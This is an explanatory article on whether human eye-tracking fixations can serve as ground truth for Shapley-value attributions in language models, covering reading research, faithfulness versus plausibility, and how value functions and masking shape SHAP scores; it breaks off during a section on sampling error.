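# Eye-tracking fixations as ground truth for Shapley attributions in language models

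## The two measurements and the idea of comparing them

An eye tracker records where a person looks while reading, and for how long. An attribution method scores each piece of a machine-learning model's input by how much it mattered to the output. Both produce numbers attached to words, so researchers can compare the two sets. Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, using eye-tracking data from programmers reading Java and attributions from SHAP, a family of methods (and a software library) for estimating Shapley values, a kind of attribution borrowed from game theory. Some researchers also ask whether eye-tracking data could serve as ground truth, the correct answer against which to judge a model's explanation.

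In an example with invented numbers, a person reads the one-line film review "The plot was surprisingly dull", and a language model judges whether it is positive or negative.

| Invented example | The | plot | was | surprisingly | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time the reader's eye rested on the word (milliseconds) | 0 | 200 | 150 | 400 | 250 |
| Attribution score for the verdict "negative" | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

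The rows look alike because the reader spent the most time on "surprisingly" and "dull", which also have the highest scores. To judge whether this similarity shows that the scores are right, and that the model's output depends mostly on those two words, we need to know what each row measures and what "right" could mean for a row of scores.

### What an eye tracker records

During reading, the eye stays nearly still on one spot, typically for a few tenths of a second or less, and then jumps to another. The still period is called a fixation and the jump is called a saccade. Readers skip some words and jump back to others.

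*A multiverse analysis of cleaning and analyzing procedures of eye movement data* describes the tracker's raw output as a stream of samples, each with a time and a pair of screen coordinates. An algorithm labels samples as part of a saccade when the eye's speed and acceleration exceed set thresholds, and as part of a fixation otherwise. Researchers then draw a box around each word (an "area of interest") and assign the fixations inside it to that word.

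Suppose the reader of the film review skips "The", rests on "plot" for 200 milliseconds, on "was" for 150, on "surprisingly" for 220 and on "dull" for 250, and then jumps back to "surprisingly" for another 180. The fixation count of a word is the number of fixations that land on it, so "surprisingly" has two, "The" has none, and the others have one each. First fixation duration is the length of the first fixation on the word: 220 milliseconds for "surprisingly". Total fixation duration sums all fixations on the word, returns included, which gives the 400 in the table. (Reading researchers also use gaze duration, the time spent on a word before the eye first leaves it. Here that is 220 again, because the second fixation came after the visit to "dull".)

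Relative fixation duration is a word's total fixation duration divided by the total for the whole sentence or text. The reader spent 400 of the review's 1,000 milliseconds on "surprisingly", so the word gets 0.40. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) compute this share for each participant before averaging across participants, so that slow readers don't outweigh fast ones.

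The invented figures are roughly realistic. Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025), in *OneStop*, recorded 360 people reading newspaper articles. In ordinary reading, the first fixation on a word averaged 194 milliseconds and total fixation time on a word averaged 307 milliseconds. Both averages exclude words that nobody fixated. Readers made about one fixation per word and skipped 36% of the words.

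The comparison needs a rule for skipped words, because the model has a score for every word, including those nobody looked at. In *EMTeC*, a corpus of eye movements on machine-generated texts, a word skipped on the first pass gets a first fixation duration of zero. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) instead averages total fixation duration over fixated words only. Both approaches are valid, but they can lead to different correlations.

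### How a model's input gets its scores

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. With further training or a suitable instruction, it can also label reviews, answer questions or summarize code. It processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer recomputes the numbers representing a token as a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights in this average are called attention weights, but they don't measure visual attention. Some researchers use them as attributions anyway, because the model already computes them for pairs of tokens.

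Other attributions come from interfering with the input and watching the output. To mask a token is to replace it with a placeholder, so that its content is gone while the rest of the text stays. Say the model gives the full review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and 0.35 once someone masks "dull". The difference, 0.55, is the score in the table. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, write the general rule as

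e_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

where f(x) is the model's output for the input x and e_j is the importance of part j. A Shapley value rests on the same kind of difference, averaged over many combinations of present and absent tokens.

Removing a word from a natural sentence also changes the rest of the sentence, so a placeholder has to take its place. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that this replacement may introduce artifacts or produce an input unlike anything in the training data. The 0.55 therefore depends partly on the placeholder.

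The other practical problem is that tokens and words often don't coincide. A model might split "surprisingly" into two tokens, while the eye tracker's box surrounds the whole word. Li and colleagues adjust the model's scores, averaging those of all the tokens that make up one element of the code. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) instead adjusts the gaze data, matching fixations to individual characters and then adding up the durations within whatever units are being studied. Researchers also have to decide how to handle punctuation. *EMTeC* credits a fixation on a comma to the word before it, whereas Li and colleagues leave brackets and semicolons out of their analysis.

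### Putting a number on the match

Milliseconds and probability differences have no common scale, so many studies compare how the two measures rank the words, usually with Spearman's rank correlation (ρ). It ranges from −1 (one ranking is the exact reverse of the other) through 0 (no tendency either way) to 1 (the rankings are identical).

By total fixation duration, the five words run: surprisingly, dull, plot, was, The. By attribution they run: dull, surprisingly, plot, was, The. Two words are off by one place each and the other three agree. With n words, no ties, and d for the gap between a word's two ranks,

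ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because five words can be ordered in only 120 ways and five of those orders give a ρ of 0.9 or higher. Chance alone would therefore produce such a result about one time in 24. Ranking also discards the size of the differences between words. The attribution for "dull" is more than five times that for "surprisingly", yet the reader spent less time on "dull", and ρ treats this only as a swap of two adjacent ranks.

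Even with the same reader and model, ρ also depends on which fixation measure is used and how skipped and split words are scored. If first fixation duration replaces total fixation duration and the skipped word counts as zero, the two orders become identical and ρ is 1. With total duration and the skipped word dropped, ρ is 0.8. If the model splits "surprisingly" into tokens that score 0.07 and 0.03, adding them gives the table's 0.10, but averaging them gives 0.05, which puts "surprisingly" behind "plot" and lowers ρ to 0.7. Any single word matters much less in a text of several hundred words, but these conventions apply to every skipped or split word, so their effects don't necessarily cancel out.

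### Faithful, or merely convincing

If the correlation is high and survives all of this, the attribution could still be good in two different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on, or in their words the model's "true reasoning process". Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in practice often means how well it matches what they would point to themselves.

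An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours words by their supposed importance. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who use this system would make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation alerts them to wrong answers, but the colouring doesn't show which words the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual grounds. If that explanation is convincing but unfaithful, it may be worse than having none.

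The same failure can occur with the film review. Perhaps most training reviews that began with "The plot was" were negative, and the model learned to rely on those three words. A faithful attribution would then give them high scores, which would look odd to a person and match the reader's gaze poorly. An attribution that gave "dull" a high score would look sensible but misrepresent what the model relied on.

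### Three meanings of "ground truth"

In this literature, "ground truth" has at least three meanings, and an argument can shift from one to another without anyone noticing.

Ground truth can mean a record of where people looked. The eye tracker is the right instrument for this, and a statement like "the reader spent 250 milliseconds on 'dull'" is as close to plain fact as the subject gets, but it still depends on how the data are processed. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, stress that fixations are the product of an algorithm, and that changing its settings may change both their number and their duration. The size of the box drawn around each word also matters, because a box that is too small misses fixations that belong to the word, and one that is too large includes fixations meant for something else. Hooge and colleagues also distinguish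 describing eye movements from using them as a stand-in for attention. Nobody can measure attention directly, so using a stand-in always involves assumptions.

Ground truth can mean a standard for what people find reasonable. The usual standard of this kind is a set of rationales, the words that human annotators mark as the reason for an answer. Brandl and colleagues observe that rationales "usually serve as ground truth" when researchers evaluate explanations of language models. Annotators asked about the film review would surely mark "dull". They would be right about why the review is negative, but that is a fact about the review and doesn't depend on any model. Scoring an attribution against such marks therefore measures plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes how researchers often quantify plausibility by how closely the highlighted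 words resemble those that people marked.

Ground truth can also mean a standard for what the model depends on. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the term this way and distinguish it from ground truth about the data, meaning the features responsible for the correct label. If the model depends on a spurious pattern, that pattern is the true explanation, and a good attribution method should report it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a study of image models, points out that the outline of a bird can't be taken as the correct explanation for the label "bird", because the model may also base its decision on the background. In the same way, a language model may base its decision partly on "The plot was".

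A gaze record is ground truth in the first sense and may be in the second. Showing that an attribution method misdescribes a model requires ground truth in the third sense, which a gaze record doesn't provide because an eye tracker takes no measurements of the model.

### Why researchers try it anyway

Comparing attributions with fixations is attractive because there is little else to compare them with. A spam filter can be tested on messages that people have already sorted, but attribution scores come with no such labels. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) identifies this as the reason explanations are harder to evaluate than predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg think people could not write the labels, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground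 Truth*, start from the fact that a single prediction can have many competing and contradictory explanations, which leaves a user with no obvious way to choose.

Researchers can construct ground-truth attributions for artificial data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues generate simple images, tables and time series in which they can remove a component cleanly and measure how much the model's output changes. In the image study, they paste geometric shapes onto busy backgrounds that don't affect the label. Components of film reviews and Java methods are harder to remove cleanly.

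Gaze, by contrast, can be recorded on real texts with almost no extra effort from the reader. Brandl and colleagues note that people can solve the task naturally while they read, without marking words afterwards. In *WebQAmGaze*, Ribeiro, Brandl and colleagues (2023) express the hope that eye movements might yield rationales without annotators marking anything by hand. But Brandl and colleagues reckon that recording gaze in a laboratory costs at least as much as collecting rationales, so they used ordinary webcams, which are less accurate. A good deal of laboratory data is already available for reuse. OneStop alone covers 2.6 million words of recorded paragraph reading, and Berzak and colleagues list model interpretability among its intended uses.

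Besides saving annotators' time, Li and colleagues had the larger aim of describing a model's behaviour in human terms. They reasoned that this would be possible if a capable model focused on the same parts of a program as skilled programmers, who understand code. But they measured the model's focus with SHAP, so the comparison could help explain the model only if the SHAP scores were already faithful to it.

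## What fixation counts and durations measure about a reader

The reader of "The plot was surprisingly dull" spent 400 of 1,000 milliseconds on "surprisingly". Treating this as a sign that the word was important assumes that the reader spent that time processing "surprisingly", and that important words need more processing. Psychologists have studied the link between looking and processing for decades, and it exists but is imperfect. The link between processing and importance is weaker, because people also slow down for words that are long, rare or confusing.

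### The eye-mind assumption

The usual argument for treating gaze as a record of thought goes back to a theory of reading that Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter published in 1980. Their "eye-mind assumption" holds that the eye stays on a word "as long as the word is being processed", so gaze time directly measures processing time. Ikhwantri (2024), in *Interpreting Reading and Writing Process of Neural Models using Eye-gaze Information*, quotes this assumption as a reason to compare language models with human gaze.

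The theory also depends on what Just and Carpenter called the immediacy assumption. *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes* (Kliegl, Olson and Davidson, 1982) describes this as the assumption that readers finish all the work they can do on a word before they leave it. If readers started on the next word early, or put off some of the work on the current one, the eye tracker would still record the right durations, but part of each duration would be time spent processing a different word.

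Just and Carpenter based the theory on 14 students reading 15 short passages from the science pages of *Newsweek* and *Time*. *Real Reading Behavior*, by Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter, then described a computer simulation that fetches the next word only after it finishes processing the current one. Readers sometimes skipped "and", "or", "but", "a", "the", "to" or "of", so the simulation has an exception that lets it skip such words.

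The best evidence for the assumption comes from experiments, reviewed in Rayner (2009), *Eye movements and attention in reading, scene perception, and visual search*, in which each word disappears 50 to 60 milliseconds after the eye lands on it. People still read almost normally, and their eyes stay longer on the empty spot if the missing word was rare. Since the word is no longer visible, the extra time must come from mental work on it.

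### Work that happens while the eye is elsewhere

According to Rayner, readers look directly at about 35% of function words (words like "the" and "of") and about 85% of content words. But readers still process the words they skip. In a 1985 experiment that Rayner recounts, Fisher and Shebilske recorded people reading a passage, deleted every word those people had skipped, and gave what remained to a second group, who struggled to understand it. So the zero for "The" in the film review can't mean that the word contributed nothing. Readers process a skipped word during the fixation before the skip and to some extent during the one after it, and both fixations tend to run longer than usual. Some of the 200 milliseconds on "plot" may therefore be time spent processing "The".

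Readers also begin processing words before they fixate them. They take in useful information from 3 or 4 characters left of the point of fixation to 14 or 15 characters right of it. Researchers established this by scrambling all the text outside a window that moves with the eye. When the window holds just the fixated word and the next word, reading slows by only about 10%.

To measure how much readers process a word before looking directly at it, researchers put a different word or a string of wrong letters in its place, then swap in the correct word while the eye is jumping towards it and vision is suppressed. Readers usually don't notice the swap, but they spend 30 to 50 milliseconds longer on the word than when they have a valid preview. In normal reading, the word's own fixation time doesn't include the earlier processing that saves this time. Readers mostly get letters and sounds from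 a preview, and seldom the meaning unless the word is short or easy to guess from the context.

The processing of one word can also continue into the next fixation. Rayner lists this effect, called spillover, among the reasons why even careful measures of looking time are imperfect estimates of processing time.

Gaze is most informative about how readers recognize and understand words. In *Eye Movements Do Not Reflect Retrieval Processes* (2004), Anderson and colleagues argue that it reveals much less about memory. Their participants learned facts about people and places, with more facts about some than about others, and later had to recognize those facts. If someone has learned many facts about a lawyer and only one about a park, the lawyer should make them slow to recognize "the lawyer is in the park". If people look at a word while they retrieve what they know about it, the extra looking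 time should fall on "lawyer".

The participants looked longer and more often at the harder facts, but the extra time was no greater on the item that caused the difficulty than on the other one. The data fit a model in which retrieval runs independently of eye movements. In this model, harder facts take longer to retrieve, and the eyes have to rest somewhere in the meantime.

Loaiza and Souza (2022), in *The eyes don't have it*, came to a similar conclusion about working memory. They studied refreshing, or briefly turning attention back to an item to keep it in mind. When participants moved their eyes spontaneously, looking at an item's location had no credible effect on how precisely they recalled it.

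*Look Here, Eye Movements Play a Functional Role in Memory Retrieval* starts from the established finding that people who are remembering something tend to look at the place they associate with it, even if that place is now blank. This shows that memory can direct the eyes. But it doesn't support interpreting fixations word by word, because a person looking at a blank part of the screen is thinking about something that is no longer there.

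### Length, frequency and predictability

A word's length, frequency and predictability affect gaze more reliably than its other properties.

Whether readers fixate a word depends mostly on its length. According to Rayner, they fixate words of two or three letters only about a quarter of the time and words of eight or more letters almost always. They also often fixate long words a second time. After length, predictability affects skipping most, and word frequency has a smaller effect.

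Kliegl and colleagues report that Just and Carpenter found each additional syllable added 52 milliseconds to the time on a word, and each unit on a logarithmic scale of rarity added 53. Syllable count, rarity and the other variables they used together accounted for 72% of the variation in average looking time between words.

Kliegl and colleagues doubted that anyone could separate the effects of word length and rarity so neatly, because long words tend to be rare. In their data from six readers, syllable count and rarity correlated at 0.62. Syllable count alone explained 32% of the variation in looking time, but it added only 5% once rarity was in the equation. Both effects exist, but the estimated size of each, in milliseconds, depends on which other variables are in the equation.

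These analyses now usually measure predictability as surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the preceding text. A word certain to come next has a surprisal of zero, and less expected words have higher values. In *Eyettention II*, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2026) estimated the effects of length, frequency and surprisal together, using recordings of 69 native English speakers and 60 native Chinese speakers. In both languages, people looked longer at words that were long, rare or surprising.

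Readers spend less time on predictable words, which complicates using gaze as a measure of importance. In the invented review "The script was bad, the acting was bad and the music was bad," most readers can predict the third "bad" and will spend little time on it, although it is as negative as the first.

A word's part of speech seems to affect looking time less than one might expect. After removing the effect of word length, Thibadeau and colleagues found that readers looked at adjectives for about as long as the nouns they modify, and at verbs no longer than nouns. Punctuation did add time, about 73 milliseconds for a full stop and about 43 for other marks.

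### An eye that ignores the words

Some of the extra time readers spend on long words would appear even if they paid no attention to language. Kliegl describes a simulation that scattered fixations over a text almost at random, keeping only the typical distances between them. Long words still received more fixation time because they take up more room on the line.

The same calculation can be done for the film review. In English, the eye typically jumps eight characters at a time on average and rests for 250 milliseconds after each jump. Suppose it does so here, but lands without regard to the words. A word of n letters then gets n/8 fixations on average, or 250 × n/8 milliseconds of fixation time.

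| Invented example | The | plot | was | surprisingly | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's total fixation duration (milliseconds) | 0 | 200 | 150 | 400 | 250 |
| Expected time from an eye that ignores the words | 94 | 125 | 94 | 375 | 125 |

Spearman's correlation between these two rows, with tied words sharing a rank, is 0.95. The correlation between the reader's gaze and the attribution scores was 0.9. In this tiny example, word length predicts the reader's gaze better than the attribution scores do.

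Averaging over readers makes the problem worse. In the simulation, the correlation between word length and looking time rose from 0.47 with two simulated readers to 0.77 with eight, because averaging cancels the randomness but keeps the extra looking time that long words get mechanically. Kliegl and colleagues conclude that researchers who average their gaze data should test an effect against what such a simulation produces, not against zero. A comparison between averaged gaze and attribution scores needs the same precaution if the scores also tend to rise with word length.

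### How E-Z Reader produces a fixation

Real readers respond to the words, and E-Z Reader, which Rayner calls the most influential computer model of eye movements in reading, describes how, step by step. In this model, attention handles one word at a time, starting with a quick familiarity check that brings the reader close to recognizing the word. The check takes less time for common and predictable words. As soon as it ends, the brain begins to program a saccade to the next word.

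The eye stays on a word while the next saccade is being programmed. Meanwhile, the reader finishes identifying the word and shifts attention to the next one, which provides a preview before the eye moves. In the model, if that next word passes its own familiarity check early enough, the reader cancels the planned saccade and aims one word further, skipping the next word. In a later stage, the reader fits each word into the sentence, and difficulty doing so can keep the eye in place or change where it goes next.

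As an invented example, suppose programming a saccade takes 150 milliseconds. For an easy word, the familiarity check ends after 100 milliseconds and identification after 140, so the eye leaves at 250 and the next word gets 110 milliseconds of preview. For a harder word, the check ends after 130 milliseconds and identification after 200, so the eye leaves at 280 and the next word gets only 80 milliseconds of preview. The harder word took 60 milliseconds longer to identify, but its own fixation was only 30 milliseconds longer. The next word lost the other 30 milliseconds as preview, so it will probably be fixated for longer. Rayner reports that human readers likewise get little or no preview of the word after a difficult one.

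In SWIFT, a rival model, readers attend to several words at once. An internal timer triggers saccades, and difficult words slow it. If SWIFT is right, almost every fixation reflects processing of several words, so no rule that credits each fixation to a single word can be correct. Some analyses of large reading datasets support this view, finding that the meaning of the upcoming word seems to affect the current fixation. Controlled experiments have mostly found no such effect, and Rayner suspects that some of the apparent effects come from saccades that fell short of their target.

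Neither model explains much about why a reader goes back. Lopes Rego, Snell and Meeter (2025), in *What determines where readers fixate next?*, point out that E-Z Reader produces backward jumps at random, with a probability that the modeller sets. On this account, the second look at "surprisingly", which added 180 milliseconds to the word's total fixation time, would have no particular cause.

Newer models learn from eye-tracking recordings instead of starting from a theory. Deng and colleagues' neural network, Eyettention II, uses the text and a person's earlier fixations to predict which word they will fixate next, where in the word the eye will land and how long it will stay. On English sentences that weren't in its training data, its predicted durations were off by about 63 milliseconds on average, compared with about 67 milliseconds for always guessing the average duration.

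That is a small gain for a model that has a language model's representation of every word. Word properties such as frequency and surprisal have clear effects when researchers pool thousands of fixations, but they explain little of how long any one fixation lasts. If one reader fixates on "dull" for 250 milliseconds, that duration is therefore weak evidence about the word.

### First fixations, totals and counts

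First fixation duration, total fixation duration and fixation count reflect different aspects of reading, so the choice of measure partly determines what an attribution method is compared against.

First fixation duration is sensitive to how common a word is. In Deng and colleagues' data, it was less sensitive to surprisal, which had its largest effects on measures that include rereading. Early and late measures can also differ in how they reflect disruption, as an experiment in Rayner's review shows. People read about someone using a pump to inflate a carrot, either in an ordinary context or in a cartoon-like story where such a thing could happen. The first looks at "carrot" were long in both contexts, but the disruption lasted into the measure that includes going back over earlier text only in the ordinary one. It seems that everyone briefly found the word odd, but that readers of the cartoon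 version soon made sense of it.

Total fixation duration combines early and late effects. It is the natural choice for capturing everything the reader did with a word, but it can't distinguish a slow first look from a quick one followed by a return.

Fixation count depends heavily on where the eye happens to land. Kliegl and colleagues found that looking time differed between words mostly because of the number of fixations, and much less because of how long each one lasted. They explain that long words get extra fixations because when the eye lands near one end, the letters at the other end are blurred, which makes a second fixation there more likely.

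Lopes Rego and colleagues analysed 66,383 fixations by 46 students and found that after 18% of them, the eye landed on the same word again. They trained a small neural network to predict the next landing place, then removed one kind of information at a time. Removing word length, or whether the reader had already fixated a word, made repeat fixations slightly harder to predict, while removing word frequency, surprisal or the meaning of the text so far did not. The differences were small and the network predicted repeat fixations poorly even with all the information, but the result fits the idea that many of them correct the eye's aim. It also means that fixation count and total duration aren't independent measures, because repeat fixations on a long word raise both.

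Even a long look that has nothing to do with aim can have several causes. Readers slow down at rare words, and they slow down and go back when a sentence has misled them about its grammar. Thibadeau and colleagues found that readers also spend longer on the important parts of a text, such as topics and definitions. Importance is closer to what an attribution score should capture. The 400 milliseconds on "surprisingly" could reflect difficulty, confusion, importance or simply the word's twelve letters, and the duration alone doesn't show which.

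### What the reader is trying to do

Gaze also depends on the task. Rayner reports that when people search a passage for a particular word, the frequency effect disappears, so they no longer spend more time on rare words than on common ones. They can also pick up information from the line below, which readers don't do. This is an extreme case, since searching for a given word takes less understanding than searching for the answer to a question, but it shows that even one of the most dependable effects in reading research depends on the reader's goal.

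Where people look depends on why they are reading, so the ZuCo corpus, which contains eye-tracking data from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences, separates "natural reading" from "task-specific" reading. Deng and colleagues used the natural reading data to test a model of how people read. Ikhwantri used the task-specific data to study models that classify sentiment or identify relations between things mentioned in a sentence. Task-specific data is the more sensible choice for judging attributions, because a model that labels reviews has a different task from someone reading for pleasure.

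Instructions can also shift the measures. Kliegl and colleagues told their readers to expect a difficult questionnaire about the text and not to reread. The warning encourages slow reading, and the ban on rereading removes much of the usual difference between total fixation duration and the time spent on a first visit.

### Programmers looking at code

Almost all of these figures come from prose and can't safely be applied to code. Rayner warns against generalizing even between reading, looking at scenes and visual search, because people with long fixations in reading don't necessarily have long fixations in the other two. Code combines features of reading and search. A programmer may read a line from left to right, then jump up the screen to see where a variable got its value.

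A fixation on a program token shows that the programmer looked at it, but not whether they wanted to know what it does, check its spelling or find their place again. Repetition is another difficulty, and it is less common in short prose texts. The same variable name may appear ten times in a function, and someone who understood it on the second line has little reason to look at it on the ninth, but an attribution method scores each occurrence separately.

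Fixations also depend on the reader's task. Researchers recorded the eye movements of 27 programmers as they either wrote a short summary of some code or read code that came with a summary. The programmers distributed their attention differently in the two tasks, although the order in which they read was similar in some ways. Attention also varied with the programmers' demographic backgrounds. A model that writes summaries is doing something closer to the writing task, so gaze from that task is a more suitable comparison.

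The same researchers mapped the gaze data onto each program's abstract syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure. For example, a condition and the statements that depend on it are separate branches. The pattern of attention over the tree didn't always match the pattern over the text on the screen, so a claim about what programmers "focus on" can change with how the program is divided.

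### How far readers agree

If two people read the same sentence differently, no attribution can match both. Deng and colleagues compared pairs of readers using MultiMatch, which scores the similarity of two fixation sequences on several scales, each with a maximum of 1. For English sentences, pairs scored about 0.85 on fixation position and 0.67 on duration. Scores for Chinese sentences were almost the same.

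These scores sound higher than they are. Sequences from E-Z Reader, which has no information about the particular person, scored 0.84 against real readers on position and 0.61 on duration. Two people reading the same sentence are thus only a little more alike than a person and a general-purpose simulation. Eyettention II did better than either, with 0.87 and 0.77, probably because it produces something close to an average reader, and an average tends to be nearer to each individual than the individuals are to one another. (MultiMatch compares whole paths through a sentence. Two readers could take different paths and still give each word a similar total.)

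Some of the disagreement between readers comes from stable personal habits. When Deng and colleagues gave their model the reader's identity, its error in predicting durations fell by about 4% in English and up to 6% in Chinese. Averaging over many readers removes the effect of these habits, but it also strengthens the advantage that long words get simply from their length.

Recordings from different laboratories can differ even more. Deng and colleagues trained their model on one set of English recordings and tested it on ZuCo, which another laboratory recorded with different texts and equipment. The average error in duration was 75 milliseconds, compared with 36 when they trained the model on ZuCo. Raw durations from two corpora therefore aren't directly comparable, even when both come from native speakers reading without a special task.

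### Which word gets the time

Researchers usually assign each fixation to the word whose box it falls in, but tracker error can make that assignment wrong. Kliegl and colleagues report a typical error of about one character in either direction for their tracker. That hardly matters for a long word like "surprisingly", but it is half the width of a two-letter word and the full width of a bracket in code. Modern laboratory trackers are more accurate, and webcams are much less accurate. Vertical errors can move a fixation to the wrong line, and Ikhwantri describes a correction for them.

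Even a perfect tracker would leave errors that come from the eye itself. Rayner notes that saccades often miss their target. An eye aimed at "dull" may land on the last letters of "surprisingly" while the reader's attention is already on "dull", and the box rule then assigns the time to "surprisingly". The two eyes also point at different letters up to 40 or 50% of the time, though seldom at different words.

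Kliegl and colleagues describe an alternative that McConkie and colleagues proposed in 1979, which doesn't use word boxes. It spreads the time of each fixation evenly over the characters between that fixation and the next one to the right. If the eye rests for 240 milliseconds and then jumps eight characters forward, each of those eight characters gets 30 milliseconds. The method assumes that readers attend to the text they are about to cross, which is roughly what the preview experiments suggest. Skipped words get a share of the time. Long words lose the advantage of being larger targets, because if readers' eyes landed at random, every character would get nearly the same time.

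## What a Shapley value measures about a model

Shapley values divide a change in a model's output among the words of a text, whereas every rule for crediting fixations to words divides up time that the eye tracker recorded. Most of the measurements behind a Shapley value come from versions of the text with words masked, which nobody has read. In the film review, the 0.55 for "dull" came from masking that word alone, but its Shapley value also includes the word's effect when other words are masked.

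### Averaging over orders

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1953, for games in which players cooperate and then share a payoff. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, set out how it carries over to language models. The players are the tokens. The value function v(S) gives the model's score when only the tokens in the subset S are present. Suppose the tokens join one at a time in a random order. Each arrival changes the score by some amount, which is the token's marginal contribution in that order, and the Shapley value is the average over all orders:

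φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(P_i(R) ∪ {i}) − v(P_i(R))]

Here n is the number of tokens, R runs over their n! possible orders, and P_i(R) is the set of tokens that come before token i in R.

In an invented example, a sentiment score is positive for praise and negative for criticism. For the phrase "not good", the score is 0 with neither word, 0.8 with "good" alone, −0.2 with "not" alone and −0.6 with both.

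| Order of arrival | Contribution of "good" | Contribution of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| "not", then "good" | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.2 | −0.8 |

"Good" has a positive Shapley value of 0.2, even though adding it after "not" lowers the score from −0.2 to −0.6. The Shapley value averages the effect of "good" after "not" with its effect on its own, and only the first occurs in the phrase.

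Shapley values always satisfy four conditions, and no other way of dividing the score satisfies all of them:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the score with all tokens present minus the score with none. Here 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.
- Null player: a token that never changes the score, whichever tokens are already present, gets zero.
- Symmetry: two tokens that make the same difference to every subset get the same value.
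- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two other scores, each token's value is the sum of its values for those two.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky regard these guarantees as axioms of faithful interpretation. But the guarantees hold for any value function, and they only constrain how the score is divided once someone has chosen one.

The averaging is most useful when words are redundant. Suppose a review contains both "dull" and "boring", and either is enough for the model to call it negative. The model's output is 0 with neither word and 1 with one or both. Whichever word is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each gets 0.5 when averaged over the two orders. A leave-one-out score (the drop in output when a single token is removed) is 0 for both words, which would suggest that neither mattered. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use a case like this to argue against leave-one-out scores.

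### The choice of value function

The simplest value function for a classifier is the probability p of the class it predicts. The ferret library, which applies SHAP to text classifiers, uses this. Another common choice is the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Log odds magnify differences between probabilities near 0 and 1, so using them can change which word gets the highest Shapley value.

For instance, in a three-word text, the difference between two words' Shapley values is the average of two differences in the model's output, one when each word appears alone and one when each appears with the third word. Suppose the model outputs a probability of 0.60 with only the first word and 0.50 with only the second, and these become 0.90 and 0.99 when the third word is added. Measured in probability, the first word leads by 0.10 and then trails by 0.09, so its Shapley value is slightly higher. When the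 same probabilities are converted to log odds, it leads by 0.41 and then trails by 2.40, so its Shapley value is much lower.

A value function can also score something other than confidence in the answer. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) study vision-language models, which take an image along with text. Such a model may answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana that is visibly not yellow in the image. To detect this, they score how close the model's answer probabilities are to those it would give from the text alone. A positive Shapley value in this game means that a token pulls the model towards its text-only answer. They also define a game based on the correct answer, in which a positive value means that the token pulls the model away from that answer. If the text-only answer is correct, a helpful token can have a positive value in one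 game and a negative value in the other. We therefore need to know what v measures to interpret a high score.

The value function also has to specify what replaces a missing token. SHAP's text masker can insert a placeholder, while *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes deleting the token or substituting a sampled one. In the film review, deleting "dull" leaves an unfinished sentence, but sampling a replacement might produce "The plot was surprisingly good", which reverses the verdict. The contribution of "dull" will probably look larger when it is replaced with "good" than when it is deleted.

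Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared six ways of removing tokens, using one model and 100 questions about images. If a method really removes the image, the model's answer probabilities should match those it gives from the text alone. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.37 when they blocked the model's attention to the removed tokens, and between 1.38 and 3.27 when they substituted something else, such as a black or blurred image. The choice of method also shifted their average bias score, which ranged from −0.33 to −0.61.

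The ranking of the questions by bias score hardly changed, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.947 between attention blocking and each alternative. This is reassuring for their purpose, but the ranking uses one summary score per question. A comparison with gaze ranks the individual words within a text, so errors in word scores have less chance to cancel out.

A researcher who fills the gaps with sampled words can draw them independently of the rest of the text or conditionally on it. Suppose a model detects city names but reads only the second word of "San Francisco", scoring 1 if that word is "Francisco" and 0 otherwise. With independent draws, "San" doesn't affect what fills the second position, so "San" gets 0 and "Francisco" gets 1. With conditional draws, "San" makes "Francisco" a likely replacement. If "Francisco" is drawn 60% of the time after "San" and almost never otherwise,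 then v(San) = 0.6, and "San" gets (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3, leaving 0.7 for "Francisco".

The null-player condition holds under both conditional and independent sampling, but it only guarantees a value of zero to words that make no difference to the game. Under conditional sampling, "San" does make a difference to the game, even though the model does not use it. Independent sampling avoids this, but it gives the model strings like "San although", on which its behaviour may be erratic.

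### Sampling error and grouped tokens

Nobody computes the full average for a text of ordinary length, because it would take too many runs of the model. Twenty tokens have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders and over a million subsets, and each subset needs its own run. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe the usual shortcut of averaging over m randomly chosen orders, which gives an error proportional to 1/√m. In the "dull" and "boring" game, a word's contribution is 1 in half of the orders and 0 in the rest, so 100 random orders give an estimate with a standard error of 0.05, and 400 orders halve that error.

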